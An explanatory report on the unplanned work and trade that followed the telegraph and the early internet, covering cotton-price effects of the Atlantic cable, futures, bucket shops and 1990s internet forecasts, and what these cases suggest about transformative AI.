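# Unforeseen work and trade after the telegraph, the internet and app stores, and what they tell us about transformative AI

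## What is an infrastructure shift, and when is new work "unforeseen"?

New communication and software networks have repeatedly created jobs and kinds of trade that their builders did not plan. The best-known cases are the electric telegraph in the nineteenth century, the internet in the late twentieth, and the app stores of the smartphone era, online shops through which outside programmers sell software for phones. Economists and forecasters return to these cases when they ask what would happen to paid work if artificial intelligence (AI) could do most of it. Some are reassured that new jobs appeared each time, though hardly anyone could have named them beforehand. Others reply that such an AI could do the new jobs too. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things. A "new" job may be a new occupation or just another vacancy, and an "unforeseen" job may be one that nobody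 imagined or one that many people imagined on too small a scale.

### Infrastructure shifts

An infrastructure shift is the spread of a shared network or platform that many others can build on. The spread may come decades after the invention.

In *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, law professor Frischmann (2005) examines what roads, telephone networks and the internet have in common, and sets three conditions for calling something infrastructure. Many people must be able to use it without using it up for others, which economists call nonrivalry. People must want it mainly for making or doing something else. They must also be able to make a wide range of things with it, including things that no one sells.

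A driver may enjoy the drive itself, but most of what society gains from a road comes from the commerce, work and visits it makes possible. Frischmann concluded that demand for infrastructure is extremely hard to measure, for its suppliers as well as its users, because the benefit arises in other people's activities. That also makes its effects hard to forecast. Whoever builds a telegraph line knows what it does, but merchants, newspapers and swindlers decide how to use it.

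Some networks leave more room for such surprises than others. Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, called this quality generativity, a technology's "overall capacity to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". Four properties raise it:

- leverage, or how much easier the technology makes a difficult job;
- adaptability, or how many tasks it suits, with or without alteration;
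- ease of mastery, or how quickly newcomers can learn to use and adapt it;
- accessibility, or how little expense, regulation and secrecy stand in the way.

Paper does well on all four, since a child can draw on it or fold it and a fishmonger can wrap fish in it. An aeroplane saves enormous effort, but few people can afford one, fly one or adapt one to other uses.

Zittrain also explained why ordinary market research tends to miss new uses. Firms can fail to see that someone using an adding machine would want a spreadsheet, because the two are so unlike. The personal computer did not depend on firms noticing, because anyone who wanted such a program could write it. Zittrain counted Windows as highly generative, even though Microsoft owned and controlled it, because outsiders could write programs for it and distribute them without asking. An app store is less generative, because its owner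 decides which programs to carry.

### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology has uses across the economy, but its full benefits come only after further inventions and reorganisation. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) defines such technologies as ones that are widely used, keep improving technically, and can enable innovation in the industries that adopt them. Its examples include steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet.

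Electricity is the standard example of this delay. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on the history site HNN. Factories still stood several storeys high around one large steam engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. In a 1990 paper quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the economic historian Paul David explained that the switch was slow because owners could not profit from scrapping steam- and water-powered plants that still worked. Electric lighting and motors did not reach half of their potential users, or begin to show up in productivity growth, until the 1920s.

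Such delays vary in length. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, because the industries that first used it made up a small part of the economy. Computing took less time to raise productivity. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology too, and that it may have its effects sooner than steam or electricity did.

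Infrastructure and general-purpose technologies overlap, but they are not the same. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, and the grid that carries it is infrastructure. Semiconductors have uses everywhere, but nobody connects to a shared network of semiconductors to build on it. An app store is a platform for many sellers, but it is too narrow to transform the whole economy alone. A forecaster who compares AI with past technologies therefore has to say whether the similarity that matters is that others can build on it or that it has uses everywhere.

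### Automation, augmentation and new work

Automation is technology taking over tasks that people did. Augmentation is technology that makes what workers produce more useful or more wanted, and so raises demand for those workers. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a study of American work from 1940 to 2018, measures both by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. It classes a patent as automation if it resembles the tasks that workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembles what an occupation produces. A 1976 patent for automatic mail-processing equipment counted as automation for mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails counted as augmentation for beauty workers, who gained another service to sell.

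Automation in this sense includes inventions that reduce the need for a service without performing it. The method also matched a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat to laundry and dry-cleaning workers, whose services such a coat makes less necessary. Augmentation has a narrower meaning here than in everyday talk about AI, where it often means any tool that helps a person work faster. If a tool doubles what each translator can produce and customers want no more translation than before, the trade needs half as many translators. The tool augments them only if people want more or better translation as a result. One invention can do both, and Autor and colleagues found that the occupations with the most automation tended to have a lot of augmentation as well.

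New work means job specialties that did not exist at an earlier date, not more jobs in existing occupations. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) identifies it by the job titles that appear for the first time in the list the US Census Bureau uses to sort people's descriptions of their jobs. If contractors hire ten thousand more electricians to wire houses during a building boom, that is more work. Installing solar panels counts as new work, since it took skills that ordinary wiring did not and the bureau added "solar photovoltaic electrician" to its list in 2018.

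The same cause can create both more work and new work. During the Second World War, the US government commissioned large factories. The counties that received them gained jobs and, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a higher share of workers in new specialties. Economists care about the difference because new work requires expertise that few people have yet, which tends to raise its pay.

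New work is seldom a new human activity. People looked after fingernails long before "Technician, fingernail" entered the census list in 2000; the market had grown until enough people made a living from it. Some new work is a wholly new activity, but it is added to the list late. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in 1910. "Airplane designer" got its own entry only in 1950. A count of new titles therefore always trails the work itself and can miss jobs that a very recent technology has created.

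### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

Nathan Rosenberg, a Stanford economist of technological change, told a conference in 1994 that the future had been "obviously not obvious" to contemporaries of most major twentieth-century inventions, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. People who repeat this point treat three different failures of foresight as one.

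An **unforeseen activity** is one that nobody predicted people would do at all. A plausible example is the job of raising a website's position in search results, which makes no sense without websites and search engines. It is hard to prove that an activity was unforeseen, since one forgotten article or novel can refute the claim. In the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty*, Rosenberg names the telephone, the transistor, the electronic computer and the gas turbine as technologies whose future uses and markets leading scientists and business people failed to anticipate. Someone less prominent may still have guessed right. Rosenberg's explanation is that inventions arrive in a primitive state and often depend on other inventions that don't exist yet. For example, lawyers at Bell Laboratories at first hesitated to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephony, but lasers carried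 telephone calls across the Atlantic once engineers could combine them with optical fibre.

**Unforeseen scale** means that people predicted an activity but got its size wrong. Mobile telephony is the clearest case. By 1981, AT&T had filed a projection with the Federal Communications Commission of 900,000 US cellular subscribers by the start of the twenty-first century, according to WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*. The commission's figure for 2000 was 109 million, about 120 times as many, according to Time's *In 1980 Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be*. Forecasts made closer to the date could also be far off. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, collected trade-press forecasts from 1991 and 1992. One was for 1.9 million European subscribers to GSM, the digital mobile standard, by 1995, but there were more than 7 million by the middle of that year.

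New work can be called unforeseen when it comes from an **unintended use** of the infrastructure, one its builders did not plan for. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to be used mainly for private messages between points that wires could not reach. He did not plan for broadcasting to a large audience, or for the work of announcers, producers and advertisers that came with it. This sense of "unforeseen" is the easiest to check, because builders leave patents, prospectuses and letters. Someone else may still have seen the use coming.

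These failures have different implications for forecasts. Where forecasters foresaw an occupation and misjudged only its size, the case doesn't support the idea that important jobs arise without anyone predicting them. Unforeseen activity does support that idea. An unintended use shows that the builders' plans were a poor guide, but it is weak evidence about how well an attentive outsider could have done.

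### New trade and new paid work

New trade is buying and selling things that people did not sell before, or using channels that did not exist before. New labour is new paid work for people. The two often grow together, but either can grow without the other.

Trade can continue while the labour behind it shrinks. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced local telephone operators with mechanical switches, one city after another. Autor and colleagues (2026) cite research by Feigenbaum and Gross showing that operator employment in those cities fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade, though AT&T still sold telephone service there. New work can also appear inside a firm without new trade. A shop that hires a database administrator, a title that Autor and colleagues class as new work linked to technology, may go on selling exactly what it sold before.

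Job titles therefore show only part of what a network sets off. In their 2024 study, Autor and colleagues thought it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they had no way to measure them. This gap grows with agentic commerce, in which AI agents buy and sell for people or firms. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by Hadfield and Koh on an economy in which such agents participate in markets and negotiate with one another. Such trade could expand enormously, in ways no one had planned, and employ hardly anybody.

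### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by doing most paid work. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy began using the term in 2016 for AI that would bring about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its staff later found that most people took this to mean something much smaller, in part because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was common. To show the scale they meant, they charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

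That definition is based on effects, and economists have since added abilities and speed. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a volume on the subject whose editors expect systems more intelligent than the most capable humans in multiple fields to bring a transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution, on a much shorter timescale. For a conference in September 2025, Agrawal and colleagues asked economists to assume that such a technology existed and to work out the consequences. They described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It refers to millions of systems that match or exceed the best human minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

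Whether transformative AI is defined by its economic effects or by its abilities matters for paid work. Steam power and machinery transformed the economy, but large numbers of people were still needed to run it. AI defined by its abilities could do much of the work people are paid for in any sector, so it might not leave the same need for workers.

### The two opposed arguments

The argument that new jobs have always appeared starts from the claim that there is no fixed amount of work to share out. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked the belief in a fixed amount as the "theory of the Lump of Labour". When machines raise productivity, people can buy more, and because their wants have no obvious limit, somebody has to meet them. Technologies also create new tasks, such as those of telephone operators, machine technicians and software designers. Jobs in farming, textiles and mining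 dwindled while jobs in medicine, entertainment, finance and software grew. On this view, our inability to name future jobs is not evidence that they won't appear, because earlier generations could not name theirs either.

The opposing argument is that this time machines can do the new jobs too. On this view, wants may be unlimited and new tasks will keep appearing, but those tasks need not go to people, because employers will give each one to whichever does it more cheaply, a person or a machine. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, writes of AI advancing toward mastery of all human cognitive work, "including new tasks that don't even exist yet". The economist Daniel Susskind has described a limiting case in which machines take over an ever larger set of tasks until the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, falls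 toward zero. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors first diminished and then eliminated.

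## What work and trade did the telegraph create that its builders did not plan?

### What the first telegraphs were for

Governments and railways were the first big users of the telegraph. From 1794 the French state ran a chain of towers whose operators relayed signals by sight, mostly military and official messages. In Britain, William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented an electric telegraph in 1837 and soon installed one along a railway, so that stations could warn each other about trains. Also in 1837, according to *Telegraph* (2008), a short history by the US Postal Service, the American painter and inventor Samuel Morse showed his own electric version to Congress. Unlike the French towers, it worked at night and in fog.

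Congress gave Morse $30,000 in 1843 for a trial telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore. After the line opened in May 1844, Morse and his assistant Alfred Vail ran it day and night to show what it could do. They sent political news and press reports and, according to USPS, helped catch a criminal on the run.

The Post Office took over the line in 1845. On 1 April it began charging one cent for every four characters, according to Scientific American's *First Week of the Telegraph*. The price was deliberately low, but the service attracted few customers. At the end of the year Morse offered to sell the telegraph to the government for $100,000. Postmaster General Cave Johnson replied that he was not convinced "its revenues can be made equal to its expenditures" at any rate of postage. The government turned Morse down and sold its lines in March 1847.

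By the end of 1845 Johnson had turned from a fierce sceptic of the telegraph into a staunch supporter, according to USPS. His remaining doubt was about money, and he was judging from one short line with few customers. Congress also had better figures for costs than for future demand, which was much harder to estimate, as Frischmann concluded of infrastructure in general. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 270*, from 1844, put the cost of an American line on posts at $350 to $400 a mile, against $662 for an English one.

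Demand grew once private companies had connected the main commercial cities. *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866* (Fessenden, 2018) reports that there were 75 such companies by 1851. Western Union came to dominate the industry after the Civil War. By 1900 its rates had fallen from $1.09 to $0.30 a message, and it still kept 30 to 40 cents of every dollar it took in. Johnson's doubt is therefore an example of failing to foresee the telegraph's scale, but an imperfect one, because Western Union had at least 90 per cent of the market in each state and could set its prices accordingly. A Post Office charging postal rates might well have lost money.

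Railways, by contrast, used the telegraph much as its British builders had planned. Trains running in opposite directions on a single track can pass only at sidings, so somebody has to know where each train is. The telegraph made this possible, so a railway could run trains both ways on one track instead of paying for two. Fessenden cites an estimate by the economist Alexander Field that puts the gain at about 7 per cent of US GDP by 1890. An infrastructure shift can evidently have very large effects through a use its builders intended.

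### The Atlantic cable and the price of cotton

The best-measured effect of the telegraph on trade comes from the cable that joined Britain and North America on 28 July 1866. Mail steamers had taken 7 to 15 days to carry news across the Atlantic, and the cable cut the delay to about one day. Laying a lasting cable took five attempts over almost ten years. After the 1858 cable failed within three weeks, the *Boston Courier* asked whether it had been a humbug.

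Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used the cable's earlier failures to study how faster news affects trade. Few people expected the fifth attempt to work, and its completion date depended on the weather. Merchants could not have planned around that date, so a sudden change in the market just afterwards probably came from the cable.

She chose cotton, which made up more than half of US exports. Newspapers in New York and Liverpool printed daily prices for the same grade. She collected prices, shipments and freight costs from these reports for 604 working days, covering a year before the cable and a year after it.

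| | Year before the cable | Year after the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest Liverpool news in New York | 10.0 working days | 1.3 working days |
| Average amount by which the Liverpool price exceeded New York's | 2.56 pence a pound | 1.65 pence a pound |
| Average daily exports, New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The price gap shrank by 35 per cent, and its variance, a measure of how widely it swings, fell by 93 per cent. Exports rose by 37 per cent on average, and their variance rose by 114 per cent.

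In the autumn of 1865, slow news delayed New York merchants' response to a rise in Liverpool's cotton price. On 30 September, demand from Lancashire spinners and millers increased, and the Liverpool price rose from 21.5 to 24 pence within two days. The next steamer reached New York on 2 October with the price of 23 September. New York merchants did not hear of the rise until 9 October, when they bid up the local price and shipped an unusually large quantity.

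An example with invented numbers shows why fresher prices made shipments both larger and more erratic. Suppose cotton in New York starts at 20 pence a pound, and the price rises by a penny for every 100 bales merchants buy. Shipping costs another penny a pound. Merchants keep buying until the New York price plus shipping equals the price they expect in Liverpool. The Liverpool price will be either 24 or 19 pence, with equal chances, and for simplicity their shipments do not affect it.

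- With old news, the merchants can't tell which price they will get. They expect the average, 21.5 pence, so they buy until cotton costs 20.5 pence in New York and ship 50 bales every time.
- With fresh news, they ship 300 bales when the Liverpool price is 24 pence, because they can afford to pay up to 23 pence in New York. When it is 19 pence they ship nothing.

The average shipment triples, from 50 bales to 150, because good news adds 250 bales to the usual shipment, while bad news can remove only the usual 50.

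American cotton production was still recovering from the Civil War, so Steinwender used smaller variations in the speed of news to check that the recovery had not caused the changes. Before the cable, bad weather delayed some steamers, and after it, occasional breakdowns cut the connection for a few days. In both periods the price gap tended to swing more when news was older. She also found that, before the cable, New York prices responded to the last Liverpool price that a ship had brought and not to the previous day's price, which nobody in New York could yet know.

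She estimated the gain at about 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a plausible range of 4 to 13 per cent. Roughly three-quarters of it came from sending cotton in the weeks when Liverpool needed it, and the rest from a larger average trade. Steadier prices mattered more than a lower average price gap because, in her calculation, the loss rises with the square of the gap. A gap of two pence causes four times the loss of a gap of one penny.

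The estimate covers one commodity in two unusual years, when American farmers grew about half as much cotton as before the war. Steinwender's basic model also explains little of the rise in exports, predicting an increase of about 4 per cent at most. It comes close to the real figure only if merchants disliked risk so much that, before the cable, they shipped less than the expected profit justified. Contemporaries did describe the old trade as risky, and one historian of the industry, writing in 1897, called it "blind speculation".

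People had foreseen this effect, though not when it would happen. On 30 July 1866 the *New York Evening Post* predicted that the cable would "tend to equalize prices" and remove an element of uncertainty from trade. Merchants went on selling the same cotton to the same mills, so this was growth in an existing trade. New kinds of trade arose because news now reached Liverpool well before the ship did.

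### Cotton sold at sea and ships sent to their cargo

Once a New York merchant could get a message to Liverpool in a day, he could sell cotton that was still at sea. Steinwender reports that Thomas Ellison, who wrote a history of the British cotton trade in 1886, claimed that this led to cotton futures in the 1870s. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a standard quantity and grade on a later date at a price fixed now.

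Futures protected merchants against a fall in price during the voyage. Suppose a merchant buys cotton in New York for 20 pence a pound and pays a penny to ship it, and the Liverpool price is 22 pence. To secure the penny of profit he expects, he also sells a futures contract at 22 pence. If the price has fallen to 20 pence when the ship arrives, he loses a penny on the cotton, but he can buy back the contract for 20 pence and gain 2 pence, so he still makes a penny. If the price rises, he loses on the contract the extra he makes on the cotton. According to Fessenden, shippers protected in this way also found it easier to borrow.

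Engel (2015) argues in *Buying time* that futures solved a problem created by fast communication, which let merchants make deals faster than anyone could move the goods. Traders had to keep track of both the promises they were trading now and the bales that would arrive later. Standard grades made it possible to trade goods before they arrived, because a buyer needed only a few words to know what he was getting. Fessenden reports research by Juhász and Steinwender, which found that the telegraph increased trade most in goods that a seller could describe without sending a sample, such as yarn and plain cloth.

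The cable extended futures trading to goods crossing the Atlantic, but Ellison's claim is too strong if it means that the cable gave rise to futures trading itself. The Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange, introduced futures in May 1865, more than a year before the cable, according to Financial History (2018). Rice merchants at Dojima in Osaka had traded them under the Tokugawa shoguns, long before any electric telegraph. Steinwender dates the first futures deals in cotton crossing the Atlantic to 1868 or 1869, and organised trading to the 1870s.

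Even merchants took time to find this unintended use, and to see that faster news let them keep less cotton in store. Liverpool's stocks did not fall in the year after the cable, but over the first five years they averaged about half their earlier level relative to the volume of trade. The new system also took away some work. Fessenden notes that the New York Cotton Exchange, founded in 1871, reduced the role of local middlemen who had lived on commissions.

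The telegraph also changed shipping. Tramp ships have no fixed route and go wherever they can find cargo. Before the telegraph, a captain who had unloaded in a distant port might have to wait there for cargo or sail on empty to look for it. With cables, an owner could learn where freight was waiting and send the ship straight to it. Byron Lew and Bruce Cater argued in 2006 that fuller ships lowered transport costs and so increased world trade. Steinwender points out that their data begin only after 1870, so they can't compare trade before and after the Atlantic cable. Tramp ships already existed, but helping to fill them was another unintended use of the telegraph.

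### News agencies, money transfers and code books

Members of the cotton exchanges in New York and Liverpool did not each have to collect foreign prices, because they could read *Reuter's Telegram*, a news digest that included cotton prices, free of charge in the exchanges' newsrooms. Paul Julius Reuter had opened his London office in 1851. His agency could sell one report to many customers, none of whom could have afforded so many correspondents alone. The business gave steady work to reporters and telegraph clerks, and the wholesale supplier of news was at most a new kind of firm. It's hard to call the business unforeseen, since Morse and Vail had already sent press reports on the first American line.

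Sending money was further from the telegraph's original purpose of carrying messages. Western Union began its money transfer service in 1871. A customer handed cash to a clerk in one city, who telegraphed an office in another to pay the recipient from its own cash. The two offices settled the debt later. The service worked because one company had offices, cash and trusted staff at both ends. Post offices already sold money orders, so money transfer was a familiar activity and at most an unintended use of the telegraph.

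Commercial code books arose because telegraph companies charged by the length of a message. The tariff of 1845 was based on the number of characters, and later companies generally charged by the word. A code book listed thousands of single words, each standing for a whole phrase. If a merchant and his agent owned the same book, one word could mean "ship 300 bales by the next steamer, but pay no more than 23 pence". This could save a firm a great deal of money on an expensive ocean cable, and compilers made a living from writing and selling the books.

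One of the telegraph's own promoters predicted the job of compiling codes, even though the job depended on the telegraph and its tariff. Francis O. J. Smith, a business partner of Morse, published a code vocabulary for Morse's telegraph in 1845, the year the line began to charge. He could not have known how large the trade would become once cables crossed the oceans.

### The stock ticker

Before 1867, messenger boys carried prices from the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange to brokers' offices nearby. One afternoon a crowd of these boys pushed Edward Calahan into the street. According to *The Material Politics of Finance* (2021), a history of the ticker in London, this gave him the idea of sending the prices by telegraph. His invention, the stock ticker, printed them on a paper tape.

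Reporters walked around the trading floor, wrote down the latest prices and passed them to telegraph operators, who sent them to a central office nearby. The office sent the prices simultaneously to every ticker on the network, where electrically driven wheels printed a short name for the stock and its price. The ticker took over much of the boys' running but created work for reporters and operators. New York eventually had 22 reporters and four telegraphists on the floor. London, whose service was less thorough, had four reporters and two telegraphists.

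*Where the Common People Could Speculate* (Hochfelder, 2006) traces the spread of stock tickers. Until 1871 only New York had them, about 700 in all. By 1886 the main company had about 2,200 across the country, and a rival had about 900 more. Brokers and banks were the obvious customers, but hotels, restaurants, saloons and cigar shops took them too. In 1889 a New York broker complained that any person could "step in a saloon and see the quotations".

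Rules affected who could use these prices as much as the machine did. In 1872 the London Stock Exchange admitted a ticker company on condition that it supply only members. The British Post Office, which had a monopoly of the telegraph, also forbade the company to send prices more than 900 yards from the exchange. These limits slowed the growth of trading by outsiders, but by the 1890s they could no longer do so. In the United States, Western Union supplied almost anyone who paid.

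### Bucket shops

Speculation became a large part of the telegraph's business, although early observers had expected quick and equal access to prices to reduce it by leaving less room for tricks. In 1854 a writer in *DeBow's Review*, an American business magazine, thought the telegraph had already cut gambling on cotton and stocks by 95 per cent. In 1890 the president of Western Union, Norvin Green, told Congress that 46 per cent of the company's messages were "purely speculative", including horse-racing odds, while 34 per cent concerned legitimate trade. Hochfelder attributes the speculative traffic to the ticker and a system for sending four messages over one wire, which together made it cheap to supply live prices to anyone.

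Some of the most eager buyers of these prices were bucket shops, where customers bet on the price movements of stocks and commodities without buying any. The first opened in New York in 1877. A shop might look just like a broker's office, with the same tickers and price boards.

In a typical bet at Haight and Freese, a large chain, the customer "bought" ten shares at $50 each and put down a margin of 3 per cent of the $500 total, or $15, plus a small commission. Nobody placed an order on the exchange. If the price fell by 3 per cent, to $48.50, the customer lost the $15 unless he paid in more. If it rose to $51.50 and he closed the bet, the shop owed him a $15 profit. A proper broker required at least 100 shares and a margin of 10 per cent, so the smallest trade in the same stock took $500 up front instead of $15.

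A bucket shop had a reason to cheat because it profited from its customers' losses, while a broker earned a commission whether his client won or lost. When many customers had bet on a rise in one stock, the shop's owners could sell a little of it on the real exchange to push the price down briefly. As soon as the low price came through on the ticker, the shop kept those customers' margin.

Office clerks were among the shops' first customers, and some stole from their employers to cover their losses. By about 1900 the shops also attracted people who believed they were investing. Ridgway Bowker, a 60-year-old typesetter from Philadelphia, opened an account with $150 in 1903 and lost $3,200, most of his retirement savings.

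Bucket shops left no business records, so every figure for their size is an estimate, often by an opponent. Reformers counted 5,000 by 1890, according to Hochfelder's *Partners in Crime*, and the biggest chains had 70 to 200 branches. Western Union's income from them is just as uncertain, because the company refused to report it separately from its income from brokers. One newspaper put the bucket-shop income at $10 million a year in 1900.

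Bucket shops took customers from the exchanges and made the exchanges look bad, so the exchanges fought them. By 1888 the price of a seat on the New York Stock Exchange had dropped from $34,000 to $18,000. The owner of a large bucket-shop chain said that traders on the Chicago Board of Trade settled about 99 per cent of their deals by paying the difference in price, without delivering any grain, and he called the Board "the biggest bucket shop on earth". In 1887 the Board's president, Abner Wright, threw two telegraph companies' equipment out of the building. That December he had some unidentified cables in the basement cut with an axe, then learned that they led to the police and fire departments.

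Legal action went badly for the Board for two decades. Most states had banned bucket shops as gambling dens, but the shops had customers sign slips promising to accept delivery, and many judges saw little difference between the shops' business and the Board's. In 1889 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the Board must either supply its prices to everyone who wanted them or stop distributing them. The Board stopped in 1890, but most bucket shops found prices elsewhere while the Board's own members lost clients. In 1892 it started distributing them again.

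The US Supreme Court ruled in 1905 that the Board owned its prices and could refuse them to bucket shops, in a case between the Board and the Christie Grain and Stock Company. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, also accepted that trades on the exchange could be serious business contracts even when nobody delivered any grain. By then the Board had spent about $120,000 on 25 years of litigation in 11 states. The ruling did not close the shops by itself, but it let the exchanges cut off the shops' supply of prices. The exchanges also passed evidence to the police, and in 1909 Congress banned bucket shops in Washington, DC. Federal investigators then shut several large chains, and by the end of 1915 bucket shops had nearly disappeared.

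Bucket shops are the telegraph's clearest case of an unintended use. Gambling was older than the telegraph, but nobody built the network so that a clerk could bet $15 on the price of railway shares, and informed people had predicted the opposite effect. The trade also had a lasting influence. In 1916 the *New York Times* reported that thousands of former bucket-shop customers had opened accounts with branches of Stock Exchange firms. Hochfelder counts this among the reasons ordinary Americans began to own shares, along with wartime government bonds and employee stock-purchase plans.

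### Operators, messengers and linemen

Jobs at the telegraph companies were the least surprising work the telegraph created. Anyone planning a line knew that it would need people to build it and send the messages, and Morse and Vail were operators themselves. The number of jobs was the surprise, since a Postmaster General who thought the telegraph could never cover its costs had no reason to expect a large industry of telegraph workers.

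An operator listened to the receiver's clicks and wrote out the message by hand, a skill that took months to learn. Messenger boys carried the paper to the customer's door. Linemen put up the poles and tied the wire to insulators, which kept the current from leaking.

Some telegraph operators found work outside the telegraph industry, in bucket shops, which were illegal in most states. Large bucket shops hired their own operators, along with electricians and linemen who ran hidden wires so that the shops could still get prices if someone cut them off. One Chicago chain, the Public Grain and Stock Exchange, had 10 telegraph operators in 1884 and 20 in 1887. When it failed in 1890, its head office employed 75 clerks and operators. These figures cover only one firm, so we can't tell from them how many such jobs there were in the country.

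Improvements in the network helped some of its workers and harmed others. The four-message system, which Western Union began using in 1876, let the company carry more traffic without putting up more wire. It therefore needed fewer linemen than it otherwise would have, but every extra message still needed an operator at each end. The ticker took work from messenger boys on Wall Street but not from delivery boys elsewhere.

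Machines later replaced the operators too. In the early twentieth century, companies began installing teleprinters, which let a typist send text that printed at the other end, so they no longer needed people who knew Morse code. The telephone, which brought in operators of its own, took much of the traffic and reduced the need for messengers. Western Union sent its last telegram in January 2006. Linemen did better, because telephone and electricity companies also had wires to put up and repair.

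## What did people expect of the internet, and what work did it bring?

### A network closed to business

The internet grew out of networks that the US government funded for research. From the mid-1980s the main one was NSFNET, which the National Science Foundation set up to connect six supercomputer centres. Universities soon joined through regional networks. By 1989 traffic was doubling every seven months (Harris and Gerich, 1996, *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service*).

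Firms could not use NSFNET to do business. The National Science Foundation's rules, which Partan (1992) posted to a mailing list in February 1992, allowed users to communicate for "open research and education" and announce new products to researchers, but not to advertise. The examples of forbidden trade were paid consulting, campus shops and tickets for sports events. The rules covered only NSFNET, not the smaller networks connected to it. According to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, commercial networks had already set up an exchange in 1991 to pass traffic directly to one another.

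The government had intended for some time to hand over the network. Kahin (1990), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, quotes federal planners who expected industry to "supplant the government" as the supplier. It is less clear when the rules changed to allow commercial traffic. The foundation's website gives March 1991, but Press (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, noticed that a copy of the rules from June 1992, reproduced in Living Internet's *Usenet Newsgroups Security*, still barred for-profit use.

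In 1994 the National Science Foundation chose companies to run exchange points where commercial networks would connect. It told the regional networks to move to a commercial provider by 31 October. All of them missed the deadline, some by three or four months. NSFNET shut down at midnight on 30 April 1995, which ended the ban on commercial traffic.

The internet's builders planned for companies to carry its traffic, but not for what companies would sell over it. Bailey and Bakos (1997) point out in *An Exploratory Study of the Emerging Role of Electronic Intermediaries* that engineers designed the internet for programs nobody had written yet, not for buying and selling. Zittrain calls this openness to new programs generativity.

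### Forecasts from 1990 to 1995

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made about the internet between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 students. They started from a list of 200 prominent internet figures, so the database probably over-represents people who took the internet seriously. They chose not to mark the predictions right or wrong. The database can show that somebody foresaw a development, but not how many people agreed.

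Press made one of the boldest forecasts in 1994, when he was a professor of information systems in California. In an article that Elon University collected, he wrote that online shopping might wipe out travel agencies and make many warehouses and shops unnecessary, and that parcel firms or new local companies might deliver staple goods. He thought the effect on employment over the coming century might be comparable to that of the move out of agriculture.

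Other forecasts recorded by Elon University were about how people would earn a living. Lawrence Roberts, a pioneer of the internet's forerunner ARPANET, expected individuals to create information and sell it without a company behind them, much as people who live on income from their own videos or newsletters do now. A 1995 article predicted that the internet would become an "auction yard" for contract workers, which anticipated the platform work that apps later organised. Another text from 1995 put 90 million of America's 124 million jobs at risk from automation and listed secretaries, bank tellers and librarians among the occupations facing "virtual extinction".

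Some people expected new kinds of work but said they could not yet tell what it would all be. Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, who studied online communities, wrote in 1992 that a "host of new professional jobs" was possible and that nobody could yet foresee them all. Their two examples, in the passage that Elon University collected, were people who would run online groups and people who would find information for others. Elon University also records that *Newsweek* wrote in December 1995 that new sorts of ventures would certainly emerge, "but we can't be sure what they'll be".

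The best-known sceptic was Clifford Stoll, an astronomer famous for tracking down a hacker. In a 1995 article he argued that shoppers needed to touch products and talk to salespeople, and that there was no reliable way to pay online. Amazon opened as an online bookshop that July, and according to Quartz, Stoll later counted the article among his worst mistakes. He was right that payment was a problem, but he took it as a reason why online shopping would fail. Another 1995 paper in the Elon University collection, on commercial uses of the web, treated secure payment as something businesses needed before they could fully profit from the web.

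People foresaw online shopping. Money's *8 Amazing Things People Said When Online Shopping Was Born* found that much of what journalists wrote about it in 1994 was roughly right, including their worries about fraud and intrusive advertising. Forecasters were much less accurate about who would do the selling.

### The forecast that middlemen would disappear

The academic argument about middlemen goes back to Malone, Yates and Benjamin's *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986), a summary of a paper published in full the next year. It examines when a firm makes something itself and when it buys from outside. An outside supplier can usually produce more cheaply because it serves many customers. But buying costs more to coordinate, since the firm has to find suppliers, compare them and guard against cheats. Computers make coordination cheaper, so they should lead firms to buy more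 from outside.

Suppose a firm can make a part for $10 plus $1 in coordination costs, or buy it for $8 plus $4 in coordination costs. Making it is cheaper, at $11 against $12. If computers halve the cost of coordination, making the part costs $10.50 and buying it costs $10, so the firm buys it.

Malone and colleagues predicted more trade between firms, not the end of middlemen. In their main example, computers had helped middlemen. After airlines gave travel agents computerised reservation systems, the agents' share of bookings rose from 35 to 70 per cent. They also expected "automated buyers' agents" that would choose a flight by rules the traveller had set, an early description of agentic commerce.

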